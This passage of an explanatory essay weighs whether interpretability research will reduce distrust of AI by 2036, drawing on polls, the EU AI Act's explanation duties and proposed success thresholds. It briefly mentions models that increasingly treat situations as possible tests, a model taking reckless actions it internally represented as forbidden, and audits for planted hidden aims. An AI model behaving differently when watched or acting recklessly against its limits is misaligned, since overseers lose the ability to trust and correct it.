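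Many people also think they already understand AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents were also asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. On average they got 48% right, about what they would get by guessing if everyone had to choose. Daily users scored 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. If people tell pollsters in 2036 that they no longer find AI hard to understand, their answers may therefore be very weak evidence that they understand it.

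It is easier to give people what they want from AI than to remove their distrust of it. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents wanted a human involved as well as AI in reading medical scans, even assuming that AI reads them better than people do. The Swedish trial tested this arrangement, which patients can accept if they trust the radiologist, even if they don't trust the software.

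None of these polls included a question about whether people distrust AI *because* nobody can explain it, so pollsters could use them to track trust in AI but not distrust of black boxes. American answers are also weak evidence about countries where people are more hopeful about AI.

### What the law requires

Governments can require explanations whether or not trust depends on them. The European Union's AI Act puts some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan, screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. The companies that make these systems must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Those organisations must have the system overseen by people who can overrule it and who know that users tend to rely on it too much. Anyone seriously affected by a decision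 based on such a system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's part in it.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. Even the later date leaves more than eight years to see what difference the duties make before the end of 2036.

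These rules don't require a company to reverse-engineer a network. A bank might satisfy them with a readable scoring formula, like the one SCHUFA has adopted, or with an honest account of which facts counted and what its staff decided. For general-purpose language models, the Act requires technical documentation and a summary of the training data, but no account of what the model computes. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, which is a useful but very limited form of transparency.

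The Act could still encourage research on explanation, because a company that cannot explain a system may be unable to sell it. Amodei says that legal duties to explain decisions already keep opaque models out of mortgage lending. But in 2025 he argued against a law that would make companies scan their models' internals, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. And an explanation that meets the legal standard may not improve human oversight. Romeo and Conti cite legal research concluding that neither the AI Act nor the EU's data-protection law deals adequately with people's tendency to follow automated advice.

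### What could change by 2036

The best reason to expect progress is that AI can now do much of the work. People were far too slow to label millions of features or neurons, and an explanation of one model was out of date when the next appeared. Teams of agents can repeat the labelling for each new model, and agents that cost a few dollars an hour have already found better training methods than experienced researchers did. If Cammarata is right that larger networks have neater neurons, labelling may even get easier as models grow.

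A great deal remains unexplained, though. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in a model from 2024. Since then, models have grown, they write down less of their reasoning, and they more often treat a situation as a possible test. Faster research also speeds up model development, so interpretability could advance quickly and still fall further behind.

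Before relying on AI explainers, regulators would also need someone to test them on models with known flaws. Better tools may also reveal problems, as when Anthropic found evidence in a model's internals that it represented its reckless actions as forbidden. A decade of successful interpretability research could uncover more such cases, which might increase distrust.

These pressures affect each group differently. Professionals who use narrow tools are the most likely to lose their distrust by 2036, because trials like the Swedish one can justify trusting them and hospitals have a strong reason to run such trials. Researchers' distrust of frontier models will probably fade only for specific kinds of fault that have been well tested. Public distrust is the hardest to predict, and AI's effect on jobs, accidents and the conduct of AI companies will probably influence it more than any discovery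 about a model's neurons.

### Success and failure in 2036

Testing the forecast requires choosing measures now and keeping them fixed. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but they would prevent people from reinterpreting the forecast later.

| Whose distrust | What would show by the end of 2036 that understanding had reduced it |
|---|---|
| Researchers | In blind tests on current frontier models, auditors who read the internals miss fewer than one in ten unwanted aims, and independent teams confirm aims that nobody planted |
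| Regulators | An agency has approved or blocked a model partly on evidence about its internals that the agency's own staff could reproduce |
| Professionals | In well-run trials, people with explanations reject wrong advice clearly more often than people who get the same advice without them, and accept right advice at least as often |
| The public | More than half of people trust AI's information most of the time, and far fewer than today give opacity as a reason for distrust |

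Auditors could show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten flaws by catching 29 in a row. This is feasible for deliberately planted flaws. For natural ones, researchers would first have to agree on what the model's real aims were. Tracking public distrust also requires a baseline, so pollsters would have to start asking people soon whether opacity is one of their reasons for distrusting AI.

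The forecast's accuracy would not always show whether explainability research had succeeded. If 60% of people trust AI in 2036, but experiments find that error rates alone produce as much trust as explanations do, the forecast will have come true for the public, with little of the credit due to explainability research. Or auditors might pass every test in the table while public trust stays at 21% because unemployment has risen and people blame AI. The research would then have succeeded even though the forecast had failed.

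Trust could also rise while AI systems remained unreliable. If people in 2036 accepted 90% of an AI's advice regardless of whether it was right, a poll would show that distrust had faded, but the users in the worked example above would catch only 2 of 20 mistakes.
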